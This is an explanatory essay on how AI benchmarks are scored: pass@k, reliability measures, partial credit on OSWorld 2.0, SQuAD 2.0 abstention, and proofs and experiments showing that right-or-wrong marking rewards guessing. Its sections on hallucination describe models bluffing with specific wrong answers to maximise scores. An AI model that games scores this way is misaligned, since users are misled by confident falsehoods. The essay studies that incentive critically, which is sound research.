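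Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The gain comes largely from problems that the model rarely solves. On one of them, Codex had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, which adds almost nothing to single-attempt accuracy but gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100. But someone still has to find the successful program. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the hidden tests to pick the best of 100 programs, and 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Pass@k is therefore a fair measure of usefulness where an easy and reliable check exists, as in much of programming, but it overstates usefulness where the user can't recognise the right answer.

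Even a few attempts can raise the figure noticeably. Seed 2.1 Pro averaged 70.4% over its three runs but had a pass@3 of 79.5%. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, though, because the averages must include some partial credit. On the tasks using the media player VLC, the model's pass@3 was lower than its average, which would be impossible if every mark were 0 or 1.

### Right every time

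Automated work often needs success on every attempt. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of completing 100 tasks in a row without an error. For a 90% chance, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. A model whose errors all fall on one unusual type of task could do much better on the others.

Google DeepMind built a benchmark to measure this kind of reliability and released it on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 questions, which people find easy and which come in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The strict measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions,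 while family pass@4 measures whether the model can succeed at all.

The top five of the 18 models had single-attempt accuracies of 96% to 98% and all scored 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 had an 80-point gap between the two family measures. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With only 136 families, the standard error at 92.4% could be as much as 2.3 points, so small differences at the top may be luck.

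The failure rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less worrying for someone who uses a model only with text. The results may also become outdated quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months.

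### All-or-nothing marks and sudden jumps

The same multiplication applies within a single task if the grader gives 1 only when every part is right. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like long failure followed by sudden success.

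This effect is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues defined these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in performance came from the choice of measure. In arithmetic, for example, scores rose abruptly with model size under exact match, which requires every digit to be right. The improvement was gradual when the researchers instead measured how far each answer was from the right one.

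They also argued that small tests can hide weak abilities. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would get all 164 HumanEval problems wrong about 85% of the time, and its score of 0% would look like a complete lack of ability.

Later work supports part of this argument. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually even though individual runs change abruptly. The survey also points to large-scale reorganisation inside the models, which does not depend on the scoring method. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is thus weak evidence that the model itself changed suddenly, though some models do seem to. All-or-nothing marks also don't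 always produce a jump. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's pass rates rose smoothly with model size, along an S-shaped curve.

A jump in the score can matter to a user even if it comes entirely from the measure. Someone who needs all ten steps done has little use for a model that gets 70% of them right, but may find one that gets 95% right very useful. But a forecaster who tracks only finished tasks would miss the progress that came before the jump.

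### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

The choice between all-or-nothing marks and partial credit can change a score by more than 30 points. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim in one task, an AI agent has to find the right amount in untidy receipts and respond to an email that arrives partway through. The earlier OSWorld had short tasks and marked them pass or fail. On the longer tasks, pass-or-fail marks would give the same 0 to an agent that achieved nothing and one that missed only a final check. The new benchmark therefore allows partial credit, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, though full completion is still its main measure.

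If $s_i$ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two scores as

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ is 1 if the agent earned all the credit and 0 otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit in the same setting. On the tasks it failed to complete, it therefore earned about 43% of the credit on average.

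These results also show where the ten-step calculation is too simple. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would have completed almost no tasks. Its failures must be concentrated in some tasks, while it passes every checkpoint in others. Full completion still fell towards zero on the longest tasks, even though partial scores stayed high.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) collects results for newer models:

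| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

From the first row to the last, full completion doubles while partial credit rises by about two-fifths. The rows are not fully comparable, because the benchmark's designers released a revised version in August 2026, after the Opus 4.8 tests, and Anthropic reported the Fable results itself.

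Full completion can hide nearly all the differences among weak models. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 0.0% on full completion but 7.5% on partial credit for its smaller, 9-billion-parameter model. The two measures can also rank models differently. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit for Qwen-CUA-Max. The model is just ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and just behind on the other. With 108 tasks, the standard error for full completion is almost 4 points, so neither lead is good evidence that one model is better.

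When a report gives only one number, readers can easily mistake one measure for the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash's published score of 59.0% is partial credit, taken from the best of three runs. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Opus 4.8 also has a score of 20.6% on the other measure, and comparing the 59.0% with that would make Gemini's score look nearly three times as high.

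## Why right-or-wrong scoring became the default

Binary scoring is much older than chatbots. Machine-learning researchers have long worked on classification, in which a program assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats is right or wrong about each one. The program usually has to choose a label, so nobody has to decide how to score an abstention.

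Methods for weighing abstentions against errors existed long before language models. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition, where a rejection means that the program declines to classify an input. But the best-known tests of language models mostly have not used such methods.

### Answers copied from a passage

Answers to questions are harder to score than labels, because people can word the same answer in many ways. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) reduced this problem by using only questions whose answer is a stretch of text in a given Wikipedia passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note in *SQuAD* that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. Hired workers wrote the dataset's 107,785 question-and-answer pairs about 536 articles. In one pair, the question is what causes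 precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity", a word from the passage.

SQuAD reported two scores, exact match and F1. F1 gives each answer partial credit for words it shares with the key, unlike SimpleQA's F-score, which combines two rates for a whole test. Suppose the key is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the response is "monsoon trough". Exact match gives 0. To calculate F1, the scorer first drops "the", leaving four words in the key. All of the response's words are in the key, and they cover half of the key's words, so F1 is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.5, or 0.67. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their mismatches were over inessential words like these.

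Neither score gave any credit for declining to answer. This mattered little at first, because every question was supposed to have an answer in its passage, and a system only had to pick the most likely stretch of text.

### A leaderboard that gave credit for abstaining

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that this guarantee let systems do well without checking whether the passage supported their answer. They released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. The workers who wrote them had to make sure each passage contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. On such a question, abstaining earns 1 and any other response earns 0.

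Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems on SQuAD 2.0, and the best scored 66.3 on F1, against 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original test. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. They made SQuAD 2.0 the primary benchmark on the official leaderboard, so a prominent ranking rewarded abstention in 2018.

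However, it rewarded something narrower than admitting ignorance. Let $u$ be the probability that the passage contains no answer, and $p$ the probability that the system's best answer is right if there is one. Under exact match, the expected marks are

$$\text{answering: } (1-u)\,p, \qquad \text{abstaining: } u.$$

SQuAD 2.0 kept binary marks and added questions on which abstaining was the correct answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the passage contains the answer, and the system has an 80% chance of finding the right words if it does. Answering then earns 0.4 on average, and abstaining earns 0.5. But if the system is certain that the passage contains the answer, it expects to earn nothing by abstaining, even if it has only a 10% chance of finding the right words.

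### Exams, sums and programs

The tests that became standard for large language models did not adopt this rule. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 questions from free online sources such as practice exams. The questions were multiple choice because generated text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, but they reported this separately and it did not affect the headline score.

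GSM8K applied the same principle to school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps and judged each solution by its final answer. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. The researchers acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

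Before researchers scored generated computer programs as right or wrong, they mostly compared them with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs written by Codex often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. One wrong symbol can break a program that closely resembles the reference, and a correct program can look completely different from it. HumanEval instead runs each program against tests, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Chen and colleagues also decided against partial credit. APPS, another programming benchmark, reported the share of tests each program passed, but only because so few programs passed every test that the strict score was noisy.

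One likely reason these tests did not follow SQuAD 2.0 is that it soon stopped being difficult. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems took 25 months to beat the human score on the original SQuAD but only ten months on SQuAD 2.0. Hendrycks and colleagues cite similarly rapid progress on other tests as a reason for building a harder and broader one. Cost may also have contributed, since MMLU reused existing exam questions while SQuAD 2.0 needed paid writers to invent unanswerable ones. In a sample of those invented questions, 7% turned out to be answerable.

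A more basic obstacle is that SQuAD 2.0's method does not carry over to tests of knowledge. Its answer key can mark a question as unanswerable because whether the passage contains an answer does not depend on the model being tested. Which exam questions a model should abstain on depends on what that model knows, so no answer key can list them for every model. Giving credit for abstaining on MMLU would have required deciding how many points an abstention was worth. There was little reason to do so in 2020, when most of the models tested barely did better than chance and the main uncertainty was whether they knew anything at all.

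### The case for binary scoring

Right-or-wrong scoring is cheap because, once a benchmark has an answer key, a program can mark thousands of responses without a person reading them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, a leaderboard for the exam's text-only questions, attributes its low running cost to precise questions with short, definite answers.

Other researchers can also repeat the measurement. Chen and colleagues published the HumanEval problems with the software that runs the tests, so anyone with access to a model could check its score. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge lose some of this advantage. Scale AI warns that a different judge or prompt could change the marks in borderline cases, and it publishes its prompts and the name of its judge.

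Binary scoring also avoids a dispute about how bad each error is. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A benchmark that deducts points for errors has to put a number on the harm, and that number can decide which model ranks higher. In the earlier example, Model A had six right answers and four abstentions, while Model C had seven right and three wrong. C leads if the penalty for an error is less than a third of a point, and A leads if it is more. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint argues that developers would struggle to agree on a penalty if the instructions did not state one. Accuracy avoids this dispute by treating an error as no worse than an abstention. This is also a judgement about harm, but every evaluator can apply it in the same way.

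A single number also puts any group of models in order. Accuracy and error rate together may not, since C has both higher accuracy and a higher error rate than A. And binary scoring gives no credit to a model that never attempts an answer. Such a model scores 0 on HumanEval, but on SQuAD 2.0 it would have come within 18 points of the best system tested in 2018.

Right-or-wrong scoring is best suited to tasks where only success counts. Chen and colleagues think the most convincing reason to score code by running tests is that programmers judge code this way themselves. Someone who wants a bug fixed gains little from a patch that almost works. If their tests are reliable, they can also discard a bad patch with almost no effort, so it does them no more harm than if the model had declined to answer.

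That last argument depends on having tests. A programmer without them might spend an hour discovering that a patch is wrong, and would have been better off if the model had admitted it could not find the fault. SWE-bench scores both the wrong patch and the admission as 0. Binary scoring therefore measures what a model can do well enough when failed attempts are harmless, but it is a weaker basis for choosing which assistant to release to the public.

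### The survey of ten benchmarks

By 2025 binary scoring had spread well beyond the tests where this case is strongest. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks in the middle of that year and published the results in their September preprint and again in *Nature* in April 2026.

The ten benchmarks came from four leaderboards. Two of these combine existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, the flagship leaderboard of a Stanford evaluation project, uses five, which its organisers chose for quality, recency and difficulty for leading models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, hosted by Hugging Face, used six, chosen partly for quality and widespread use. Three benchmarks appear on both lists, so together they supply eight. The other two are SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which each have their own leaderboard.

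| Benchmark | Leaderboard | How it assigns marks | Binary | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| IFEval (following instructions) | HELM, Open LLM | Check of each instruction | Yes | None |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | HELM | Equivalence to the key | Yes | None |
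| WildBench (real users' requests) | HELM | Rating from 1 to 10 | No | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | Yes | None |
| MATH, level 5 (competition mathematics) | Open LLM | Equivalence to the key | Yes | None |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | Open LLM | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | Its own | Software tests | Yes | None |
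| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Its own | Multiple choice or equivalence to the key | Yes | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary scoring. WildBench is a partial exception, although the wording of its scale may also favour guessing. IFEval is only loosely binary, because it combines several yes-or-no marks into one score. Its tasks also involve writing text with a certain length or layout, so "I don't know" is rarely an appropriate response.

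The classification is fairly secure because readers can check it against each benchmark's published rules. The selection is more open to question. Adam Kalai and Edwin Zhang chose the benchmarks while working at OpenAI and gathering evidence for an argument that evaluations reward guessing. A different selection could have given a different count, because HELM contains hundreds of evaluations and some accept "I don't know", including the Bias Benchmark for QA on its safety leaderboard. The sample is also so small that, even if Kalai and Zhang had drawn it at random, a result of nine out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

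The Open LLM Leaderboard also stopped updating in 2025, but Kalai and colleagues kept it because it had been among the most widely cited. There is some independent evidence that the ten benchmarks they chose mattered. Google and OpenAI had both published results on several of them, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, included six, counting MATH. Their survey is good evidence that binary scoring dominated the best-known general benchmarks in mid-2025, but it does not show what percentage of all benchmarks used it.

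### Reporting since the survey

Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 used accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues describe this practice as common and contrary to what the test's designers intended. Epoch AI also reports accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, and its FrontierMath benchmark is binary too.

Other reports separate errors from abstentions. OpenAI published all three rates (right, wrong and abstained) when it compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini in 2025. Kalai and colleagues also point to the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. On the ten-question test, A would score 6, C 4 and B 2.

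Partial credit has also become more visible, as in Google's published score for Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld 2.0. With partial credit, a model can earn points for finishing part of a task but still earn nothing for admitting that it cannot do the rest.

Scale AI's leaderboard lists both accuracy and calibration error but ranks models by accuracy alone. Models have to state their confidence along with each answer, and calibration error summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy. In March 2026 the first-placed model had an accuracy of 37.7% and a calibration error of 57%. Ranking by calibration error would have moved it to joint eleventh place. The model with the lowest calibration error, 36%, was tenth by accuracy.

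Scale AI treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that gave every answer with 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the maximum error if they were all right. Real models are far from both extremes, so calibration error is still a useful warning about overconfidence, but it does not measure how many false answers a user would receive.

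In a September 2026 position paper, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar argues that research on abstention has not reformed the dominant leaderboards. The main evidence is that MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test) give no credit for abstaining. This is true, but it is weak evidence about current rankings, because Scale AI already describes MMLU results as no longer a strong signal of progress among leading models. Ravikumar also lists developments that point the other way, such as a knowledge index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and a live factuality leaderboard that reports how often models hedge.

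These examples show that some major developers and evaluators use alternatives. But the examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to establish whether most scores published with new models in late 2026 are still binary.

### Why hallucination tests have had less influence

Tests for false answers have existed for years. Ravikumar notes that TruthfulQA gave credit for truthful but noncommittal answers in 2022, and that HELM included calibration among its measures in 2023. But hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", according to the 2025 AI Index, quoted in OpenAI's preprint.

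Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the number of tests that score answers as right or wrong. They contrast hallucination with some chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can correct that habit, because dropping the word has almost no effect on any other score. Abstaining more often, however, lowers accuracy wherever the model would sometimes have guessed right. Suppose a developer makes a model abstain on the 10% of questions where it is least sure, and the model would have answered 30% of those correctly. Its accuracy falls by 3 percentage points on every binary benchmark with a similar mix of questions, so the developer improves the model's score on one hallucination test but lowers it on perhaps nine other tests.

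In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining lowered the accuracy of leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell by between 3 and 13 points for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed two-thirds of Gemini's wrong answers.

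Right-or-wrong scoring may also have become the default because a hallucination test is harder to build than a quiz. A long reply can contain many vague claims, and researchers disagree about which of them count as hallucinations. Another plausible reason is that a dedicated test can lose its purpose when other people report its results, as happens when a headline gives only the accuracy on SimpleQA.

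Developers have worked to reduce hallucinations despite the limited uptake of the tests. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and they credit several techniques, including web search. Web search can reduce errors without lowering accuracy, because it supplies answers that the model would otherwise have to guess. Reducing errors conflicts with binary benchmarks when a question remains uncertain after the search, because the model can then avoid a likely error only by giving up the chance of a point.

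## Why guessing scores better than admitting ignorance

A model that abstains gives up its chance of a point, and the value of that chance is easy to calculate. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected marks are

$$\text{answering: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p, \qquad \text{abstaining: } 0.$$

Answering is better whenever $p$ is above 0. This holds even for a test-taker who dislikes risk, because a wrong guess earns 0, the same as abstaining.

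### How much a guess earns

How many points guessing gains depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a model knows none of the answers on a 1,000-question test. Random guessing would score about 250 points if every question had four options, and about three if every question asked for a stranger's birthday. Both scores beat the 0 the model would get by admitting ignorance, but guessing produces three wrong answers for every right one on the multiple-choice test and 364 on the birthday test.

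Partial knowledge makes guessing more valuable. If a model can narrow a birthday to autumn, it has about 91 dates to choose from instead of 365, and its chance of guessing correctly rises to roughly 1.1%. "Sometime in autumn" is true, but it earns 0 if the key requires a date. Binary scoring therefore favours naming a specific date, even one that is probably wrong, over giving a true but vague answer. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint compares this with written exams, where students who are unsure bluff with specific answers such as "September 30".

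### Observation 1 and its proof

Kalai and colleagues show that the same holds for any question and any state of knowledge. They call this result Observation 1. As before, $\mathcal{R}_c$ is the set of plausible responses to question $c$, $\mathcal{A}_c$ is the subset that abstain, and $g_c$ is the grader. The test-taker doesn't know which responses the grader will mark 1, but it has beliefs about this, which $\rho_c$ represents as a probability distribution over possible binary graders. Then

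$$\mathcal{A}_c \cap \underset{r \in \mathcal{R}_c}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[g_c(r)] = \varnothing.$$

The expectation is the mark the test-taker expects for response $r$, and the arg max is the set of responses with the highest expected mark. The formula means that this set never contains an abstention.

The proof is short. Every binary grader gives 0 to every abstention, so the expected mark for abstaining is exactly 0. Every binary grader also gives 1 to at least one response, which can't be an abstention. The test-taker can therefore be certain that some response is right, even if it has no idea which. The probability that at least one response is right can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so

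$$\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}_c} \Pr[g_c(r) = 1] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{some } r \text{ has } g_c(r) = 1] = 1.$$

There are finitely many plausible responses, and their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above 0. That response has a higher expected mark than any abstention. In the birthday example, the probabilities of the 365 dates add up to 1, so the most likely date has at least a 1-in-365 chance of being correct.

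OpenAI's preprint calls the proof trivial. Whether the result applies to a real test depends on whether the test meets its assumptions. One is that at least one plausible response is correct. If a question is so flawed that no response would earn the point, guessing only ties with abstaining. Another is that abstentions earn nothing, which is false for the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and for the questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA whose correct answer is "unknown".

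For guessing to be the rational choice, the test-taker also has to know that the marks are binary. FrontierMath's prompt states this, but many benchmarks give the model only the question, and a model that expected to lose points for errors could reasonably abstain. But a model that guesses out of habit gets the same marks as one that has worked out the odds, so its developer sees the same higher score.

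Observation 1 also assumes that the test-taker's only goal is to maximize its expected mark. A model that is also trained to be honest may admit ignorance instead of guessing, though this will lower its expected mark.

### Facts that appear only once in the training data

The incentive to guess matters only when a model is unsure, and pre-training leaves every model unsure about many facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

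Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training data, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's 2025 post compares this difference to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled photographs, but no algorithm could learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting errors, based on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. They find that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate on facts without a pattern should be at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound isn't useful for national capitals,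 which all appear many times and which models seldom get wrong.

The share of facts that a model has seen only once helps predict its errors, even though it could have memorised those facts, because that share indicates how often it will face facts it has never seen. This follows from an estimate that Alan Turing devised. In a large random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, about a fifth of further statements would concern people whose birthday is missing from the corpus.

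The model can't have learned anything about those missing dates, so the proof in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' paper treats them as if they were drawn at random after training. Any date the model gives therefore has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. It could avoid these errors by abstaining, but a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does, and that text gives dates.

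The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate. For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, these total about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples, which would lower the guaranteed error rate in the example from 20% to about 18%. With one million examples, they total about 12 points, which would lower it to about 8%.

The theorem also describes a simplified world in which the training data contain no errors, each fact has only one wording, the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, and users ask about each fact as often as the training data mention it. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when the data contain errors, when facts have several wordings or when users ask different questions. Dropping the assumption of calibration can have the opposite effect, because a model that abstained on every unfamiliar name would avoid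 the errors but be badly calibrated in this sense. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also assumes calibration when it uses the singleton rate to estimate hallucination. The result therefore applies to models straight after pre-training. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because later training can teach a model to abstain.

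Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control fully. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can be lower than that share because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. When they intentionally increased miscalibration by repeating a small part of the training data, hallucination fell by up to 40%.

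These results support the direction of the relationship but are weaker evidence about its size in a commercial model, because Miao and Kearns found that the exact numbers varied a good deal with the type of model and the data. Errors also have sources other than facts that appear once. Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though published books and articles tend to be mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

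### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

When a model doesn't know an answer, it can guess or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues tested how much this choice affects accuracy in two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once with no added instruction and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

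| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, but it gave about 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Its accuracy lead was only 2 points in the separate run that OpenAI published in 2025.

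After the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The difference in accuracy between the two models was statistically significant both before and after the instruction ($P < 0.01$). GPT-5-mini could probably recall at least as much as o4-mini all along and had come second because it abstained.

The table also lets us estimate $p$ for the questions GPT-5-mini had declined. When told to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of the test, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the additional questions. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. It was therefore fairly good at identifying questions it was likely to get wrong, but this did not improve its accuracy score.

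A small deduction for wrong answers would have changed the result on the plain questions. Let $L$ be the number of points a wrong answer costs. GPT-5-mini scores higher when

$$16.0 - 20.8L > 20.6 - 76.8L, \quad \text{that is, when } L > \frac{4.6}{56.0} \approx 0.08.$$

If each wrong answer lost a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would beat o4-mini by 13.9 to 12.9. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, the break-even deduction is even lower, about 0.04. So choosing o4-mini makes sense only for someone who considers a wrong answer almost harmless, such as a quiz player who loses nothing by it. If the deduction were a full point, both models would score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered. How large the deduction should be is a separate question for the theory of scoring rules.

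### From incentive to cause

The conclusion that binary scoring is why chatbots make things up goes beyond the arithmetic. It combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing is optimal under binary scoring, given the assumptions above. Experiments can't overturn the proof, but a particular benchmark may not meet its assumptions.

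The claim that choosing models by accuracy favours those that guess is about developers' decisions, and only part of it follows from the proof. OpenAI's preprint compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that one signals its uncertainty and the other always guesses. The guesser must score higher on average. Real models also differ in what they know, so a cautious model can still score higher if it knows enough more than the guesser. Between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the model that guessed more had the higher accuracy. Abstaining also lowered accuracy for all four leading models in the experiment described earlier. These results show that the effect can be large enough to decide a comparison, but they all come from SimpleQA and don't show how often developers choose models by accuracy.

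The effect also varies greatly between tests. If a model abstains on half the questions because it knows nothing about them, it loses 12.5 percentage points compared with guessing on a test with four options per question. On a test of birthdays it loses about 0.14 points, which a developer comparing scores wouldn't notice because it is far less than the margin of error on 1,000 questions. This is a problem for the argument, since an invented birthday is one of its standard examples. Binary scoring could still encourage such inventions indirectly, if a model learned to guess on questions where guessing raises its score substantially and then did the same where it hardly helps. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover how models generalise.

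The remaining claim, that binary scoring causes today's models to hallucinate, needs further evidence. Kalai and his co-authors have sometimes been careful on this point. In its post, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they encourage guessing. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a co-author of the OpenAI preprint, described the work in a December 2025 talk as "entirely theoretical". He presented the pre-training result as proved and the advice to penalise errors in post-training as a suggestion.

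The incentive to guess is certainly not the only influence on how a model answers. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training data with complete confidence. It isn't guessing in that case, so a penalty for guesses would not by itself stop it. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the plain questions unanswered, even though the field mostly ranked models by accuracy.

Adding an instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%, but this shows only that a model will guess when told to. It doesn't show whether scoring that the model was never told about had already made it more or less inclined to guess. Comparing finished models can't show this either, because o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differ in much more than how their developer scored them. A better test is to train copies of the same model with different scores for abstaining and see whether their error rates diverge.

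## How right-or-wrong marks enter post-training

Developers can use right-or-wrong marks to choose between versions of a model or as a reward in training. Ravikumar distinguishes the two uses because changing how leaderboards score answers would directly affect only the choice of versions. It would affect the reward only where a benchmark also supplies training questions. For example, developers report accuracy on GSM8K's test problems and train models on a separate set of its problems.

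### Choosing versions by their scores

Most developers publish little about how they choose between versions, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has documented the process for two families of open models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. They tested each version on a development suite of 12 benchmarks and averaged the scores with equal weight. Eight of the 12, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Another tests safety and gives credit for refusing harmful requests, which is different from admitting ignorance.

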